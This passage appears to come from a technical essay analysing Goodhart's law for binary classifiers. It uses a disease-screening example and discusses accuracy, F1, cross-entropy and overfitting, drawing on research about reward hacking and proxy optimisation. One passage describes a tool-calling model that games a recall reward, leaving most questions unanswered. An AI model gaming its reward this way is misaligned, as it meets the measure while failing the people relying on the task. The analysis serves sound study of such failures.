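- **Regressional:** the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest proxy value also selects for lucky noise.
- **Extremal:** the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds beyond its design limits.
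- **Causal:** someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades.
- **Adversarial:** other people respond to the proxy. In a possibly invented story from colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

The causal variant hardly arises here. As Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out, choosing an algorithm for its score on test inputs doesn't change how well it performs. The adversarial variant could affect a fraud classifier once fraudsters learn which payments it flags, but nobody reacted to the classifier in any of the earlier failures.

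A failure is a case of Goodhart's law when the measured score is close to the best achievable but the goal is still missed. In the blood-test example, training on soft accuracy ended at 98% with no patients flagged. This was not a Goodhart failure, because more optimisation would have served the goal: a score of 100% was possible, and reaching it would have meant finding all 200 positive patients.

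| Failure | Measured score | Result for the goal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the screening data | 98.0%, the maximum | No patients found | Goodhart: extremal, or plain misspecification |
| Recall as a reward for tool calls | 98.3% | 97% of questions left unanswered | Goodhart, through misspecification |
| Threshold chosen on 1,000 cases with meaningless scores | F1 of at least 0.040 | Expected F1 of 0.024, when 0.039 was possible | Goodhart: regressional |
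| F1 averaged over batches of 32 | 0.524, the highest of the four rules | F1 of 0 on the whole dataset | Goodhart, but only for the batch average |
| Soft F1 with every score at 0.0001 | 0.0002 | No patients found | Failed training |
| Soft accuracy in the blood-test example | 98%, when 100% was possible | No patients found | Failed training |

### Two readings of the accuracy failure

The four screening rules show why accuracy looks like the extremal variant. As the rule changes from flagging everyone to flagging B and C, then only C, then nobody, accuracy rises from 2.0% to 91.1%, 97.5% and 98.0%. F1 also rises at first, from 0.039 to 0.258 and 0.375, then drops to 0 at the last step. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the effect by how far the true reward ends up below its peak. With F1 as the true reward, it falls here from the highest of the four values to the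 lowest.

On the other reading, the developer specified the wrong objective and nothing collapsed. Accuracy gives a missed patient and a false alarm the same weight, which is unsuitable for a screening programme. Because η is below 1/2 in every group, labelling everyone negative maximises accuracy, so the result is predictable before training and takes no optimisation to reach. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns that an accuracy of 97% may look fine in a publication even though the trivial classifier gets 99% at an imbalance of 1:100.

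The two readings suggest different remedies. Against the extremal variant, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing an option with a high but not extreme proxy value. Stopping at 97.5% accuracy would give the best F1 here. But the developer would have to check F1 to know to stop there, and could then have optimised F1 from the start. Misspecification is therefore the more useful diagnosis. The extremal reading explains why accuracy seemed trustworthy, since accuracy ranks the other three rules correctly.

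### Small samples and small batches

Choosing a threshold on too few cases is an example of regressional Goodhart, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* lists the winner's curse under the same heading. It calls this the most benign of the four variants because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet, even if its score is too optimistic.

That advice fails for F1 because the noise differs between thresholds. In the earlier example with meaningless scores, flagging the top 30 cases has an expected F1 of 0.024, while flagging everyone has an F1 of 0.039. Yet flagging the top 30 gets the higher F1 in nearly half of all tuning sets.

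*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) constructs a similar case. The goal V follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy equals V plus an error, which has a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero for every V, yet selecting for ever higher proxy values brings the expected V back to 0, because the highest proxy values come from mediocre options with large positive errors.

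Fresh data corrects the inflated score but doesn't improve the choice of threshold. For that, the developer needs more tuning data or fewer candidate thresholds.

Batch-averaged F1 goes wrong even without noise. If 0/0 counts as 1, flagging nobody has the highest average in batches of 32, as calculated earlier. A model that learns to flag nobody therefore maximises a quantity that no one meant to optimise. F1 itself still works as a measure, because this model scores 0 on the whole dataset. The developer should correct the calculation and keep the metric.

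### Why a plateau is not a Goodhart failure

When soft F1 gets stuck near zero, the measured score is as bad as the classifier. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise the common assumption that a trained model satisfies its training objective. They use a standard breakdown of the shortfall into three parts:

- approximation error, because the model can't represent the best solution;
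- estimation error, because the training data are only a sample;
- optimisation error, because training stops short of the best solution for that sample.

A screening model that can score the three groups separately could reach a soft F1 of 0.375. If it is stuck at 0.0002, almost all of the shortfall is optimisation error, which a warm start or a different optimiser can remove. Changing the optimiser can't solve the problem with accuracy, because the most accurate rule flags no one.

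Maier and colleagues argue that such errors can still matter for Goodhart's law. They say that unless developers can describe the gap between the goal and the trained model mathematically, they can't tell whether it is harmless or will become dangerous under further optimisation, and they can't predict the breaking point. Their argument is about general-purpose AI, whose intended goal no one can write as a formula. For a binary classifier, the developer can often find the breaking point by checking whether a calibrated model gives any group a probability above 1/2.

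### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal definition. A pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected rewards under the two functions. Let π flag group C and π′ flag nobody. Moving from π to π′ raises accuracy from 97.5% to 98.0% and lowers F1 from 0.375 to 0, so accuracy and F1 disagree in exactly this way.

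The definition doesn't strictly cover F1, because it applies to expected rewards and F1 is a ratio. But the sum used earlier to find the best F1 has the right form: 2TP − 0.375 × (positive cases + flagged cases). It is 0 for flagging group C and −75 for flagging nobody. Accuracy and this reward are therefore hackable under the original definition.

Very few pairs of reward functions are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies identically or one of the functions is constant. In the screening example, two reward functions that differ even slightly in the relative weight they give the two errors form a hackable pair.

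If only a finite set of policies is allowed, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist. For example, accuracy and F1 give the same ranking of the three rules that flag at least one whole group. But forbidding the all-negative classifier doesn't make accuracy safe if the model may flag part of a group. The most accurate remaining rule then flags a single patient from group C, with an expected accuracy of 97.9975% and an F1 of about 0.004.

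Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Training may never reach the policies that the two rewards rank differently.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that unhackability is too strict a standard for reasonable proxies, because only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets it. Some standard is still needed to exclude proxies that were never good, such as the negative of the true reward, which also lowers the true reward when maximised. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the 2024 paper's definition, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if maximising it yields a lower true reward than the reference policy does.

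If a clinic currently flags group C, whether a decision is correct correlates at about 0.49 with the case's contribution to the F1-based reward, so accuracy is a reasonable proxy. It is also hackable, because maximising it lowers F1 from 0.375 to 0. If the clinic currently flags nobody, accuracy is not hackable, because F1 can't fall further. For the tool-calling model trained on recall, the natural reference is the model before training. Training lowered F1 from 85.6% to 32.8%, which counts as hacking.

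### Cross-entropy as a proxy that works

Cross-entropy is itself a proxy for accuracy, and the two also form a hackable pair. In the earlier example with two yes-or-no tests, switching from test 2 to test 1 improves cross-entropy from 0.273 to 0.250 but lowers the best possible accuracy from 92% to 90%. With test 1, the most accurate rule flags nobody.

Cross-entropy differs because the guarantee described earlier bounds the excess error rate in terms of the excess cross-entropy. Accuracy may fall at times while cross-entropy is decreasing, but it must approach its maximum as cross-entropy approaches its minimum. There is no such guarantee that F1 will approach its maximum as accuracy does. A model can still choose the wrong one of the two tests despite the guarantee for cross-entropy, because a model that can use only one test never gets close to the lowest possible cross-entropy.

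Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify proxies by what happens to the goal, on average, as the proxy approaches its maximum:

| Outcome | Goal | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Reaches its maximum | Stays informative |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum | Stops being informative |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | |

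For a model that can represent η, cross-entropy behaves like a benign proxy for accuracy. Once every score is on the correct side of 1/2, accuracy is as high as it can be, and further improvements in cross-entropy don't change the predictions. Using accuracy as a proxy for F1 on the screening data is a strong case of Goodhart's law. As a rule's accuracy approaches 98.0%, it flags fewer patients and its F1 falls to 0.

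Cross-entropy is also easier to optimise. In the blood-test example and on the mammograms, it led to more accurate classifiers than soft accuracy did. Replacing accuracy with a proxy can therefore improve accuracy if it removes more optimisation error than it adds through misspecification. On the vehicle and frog images, however, soft accuracy gave the more accurate networks.

A calibrated model can have the lowest possible cross-entropy and still have an F1 of 0 because it flags nobody at a threshold of 0.5. It only needs a suitable threshold, so this is not a Goodhart failure of cross-entropy.

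Even a good proxy can mislead when developers use it to compare models. *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* (2022) compares a logistic regression with a random forest on census data. The logistic regression, trained to minimise cross-entropy, had 25% lower cross-entropy, and the random forest, trained to minimise impurity, had 20% lower impurity. Both results come from held-out data, so overfitting doesn't explain them, and the paper attributes them to Goodhart's law. But the two models had similar AUROCs, so neither had missed the goal of ranking people well. The example shows a weaker effect, in which a model scores better on the measure it was trained to optimise. Recalibrating the forest's scores before comparing cross-entropy would show how much of the 25% gap comes from worse probabilities and how much from worse ranking.

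### When overfitting breaks the guarantee

The guarantee is about the expected cross-entropy on new cases, but training minimises the average cross-entropy over the training cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe this as a gap between the goal, which is the expected loss under an unknown distribution, and the measure, which is the loss on a sample.

Suppose the screening records contain details unique to each patient, so a large model can memorise every training label. Its training accuracy is 100% and its training loss is almost zero. For a new patient, it predicts with 99.9% confidence the label of a random training patient from the same group.

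| | Training cases | New cases | Best possible on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.001 | 0.227 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| F1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.375 |

On new cases, the model has a worse cross-entropy than the 0.098 achieved by giving everyone a score of 0.02, and it is less accurate than flagging nobody. This meets the test for a Goodhart failure, with the training loss as the measured score. Overfitting often develops gradually. At first the model learns patterns that also hold for new cases, so the loss falls on both the training data and new cases. Once it has learned these patterns, it can lower the training loss further only by fitting chance features of the sample, and the loss on new cases may rise.

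*Goodhart Taxonomy* treats many cases of overfitting as extremal and recommends regularisation, which includes penalties on large weights. Developers also often stop training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise. But cross-entropy and accuracy needn't get worse at the same time. If a model becomes over-confident and scores all of group C at 0.001, its cross-entropy on new cases rises from 0.068 to 0.106, but its predictions at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. A developer who cares only about accuracy should therefore track held-out accuracy too.

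A near-zero training loss doesn't prove that a model has overfitted. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that modern networks often do best on new data when they have far more parameters than they need and fit the training data perfectly. As the training loss falls, the loss on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, so held-out data are needed to tell whether the training loss has stopped being a good proxy for performance on new data.

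### Whether bounded metrics can fail catastrophically

Kwa and colleagues study how bad the outcome can get when the proxy is the sum of the goal V and an error X. They call the result catastrophic if selecting for ever higher values of V + X leaves the expected V no higher than with no selection at all. They prove that this happens under these conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
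- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail. For large x, the sum of two independent draws is about twice as likely to exceed x as a single draw.
- High values of V are much rarer than high values of X. Formally, tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows, for some p > 1.

Accuracy and F1 don't meet these conditions. Both lie between 0 and 1. If accuracy is the proxy and F1 is the goal, the error is accuracy minus F1, which lies between −1 and 1 and so can't have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

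This offers little reassurance, because the companion theorem, which guarantees a good outcome when errors have light tails, requires a goal without an upper limit, and F1 has one. Both theorems also require the error to be independent of the goal. In the screening example, the error is 0.60 for flagging C, 0.65 for flagging B and C, and 0.98 for flagging nobody, so it is largest where F1 is lowest. Maximising accuracy therefore drives F1 to its minimum, whereas in the catastrophic case the goal only returns to its average. F1 cannot fall below 0, but a classifier with an F1 of 0 already misses every patient.

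One of the losses described earlier combined a bounded goal with an unbounded measure. When Bénédict and colleagues put the raw outputs z into the F1 formula, the result could reach 24. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an exponentially distributed error. Beyond a certain point, selecting for a higher measure neither improves nor harms the goal. With a power-law error, which produces extreme values more often, further selection can make the goal worse. Cross-entropy can also grow without limit, but only for bad predictions, and because it can't fall below zero, a model can't keep improving its score indefinitely.

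Bounding a reward can also cause misspecification. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose rewards are clipped to a fixed range, so every loss beyond that range gets the same penalty. Similarly, accuracy and F1 count a missed patient the same whether the disease is mild or fatal.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a proxy in a complex environment causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this result Goldilocks' Law. The accuracy example is similar, since the third of the four rules is better than the last. But a classifier can only choose between two labels, so the developer can work out its worst outcome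 in advance.

### Whether there is a true goal to miss

All of these definitions assume a goal that exists apart from the measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines how much this assumes, using a model in which the goal depends on many features of the world and the proxy on only some of them. If resources are limited and the proxy increases with every feature it includes, maximising it drives the features it omits to their lowest possible values. Recall follows this pattern because it ignores true negatives, and a classifier that maximises recall by flagging everyone has none.

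Accuracy doesn't fit the model, because it counts both true positives and true negatives. It better fits another kind of proxy Neth mentions, an unweighted sum used in place of a weighted one because no one knows the right weights.

Neth shows that the condition used in an earlier analysis by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell excludes any goal with a lower limit, such as F1. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some feature the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today and every outcome with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today. This requires only a ranking of outcomes, not exact numerical values. If a clinic currently flags group C, true negatives meet the condition, because flagging everyone would lower F1 from 0.375 to 0.039. If the clinic currently flags nobody, true negatives don't meet it, because even a poor proxy that leads the clinic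 to flag everyone would raise F1 from 0 to 0.039.

Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, rejects the idea that proxies succeed or fail, because abstract goals have several meanings and usually can't be turned into a single concrete measure. This is a fair objection to treating F1 as the true goal of screening. "Find the sick patients" doesn't settle how many false alarms are acceptable for each patient found. A clinic that can afford 1,000 follow-up examinations may prefer to flag both B and C, which finds 155 patients instead of 75, even though F1 is lower.

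But we can call the all-negative classifier a failure without specifying the goal exactly. Flagging group C finds 75 patients and raises 125 false alarms, so it is better than flagging nobody for anyone who thinks missing a patient is more than 1.67 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who puts the ratio lower should flag nobody, and the most accurate classifier meets their goal.
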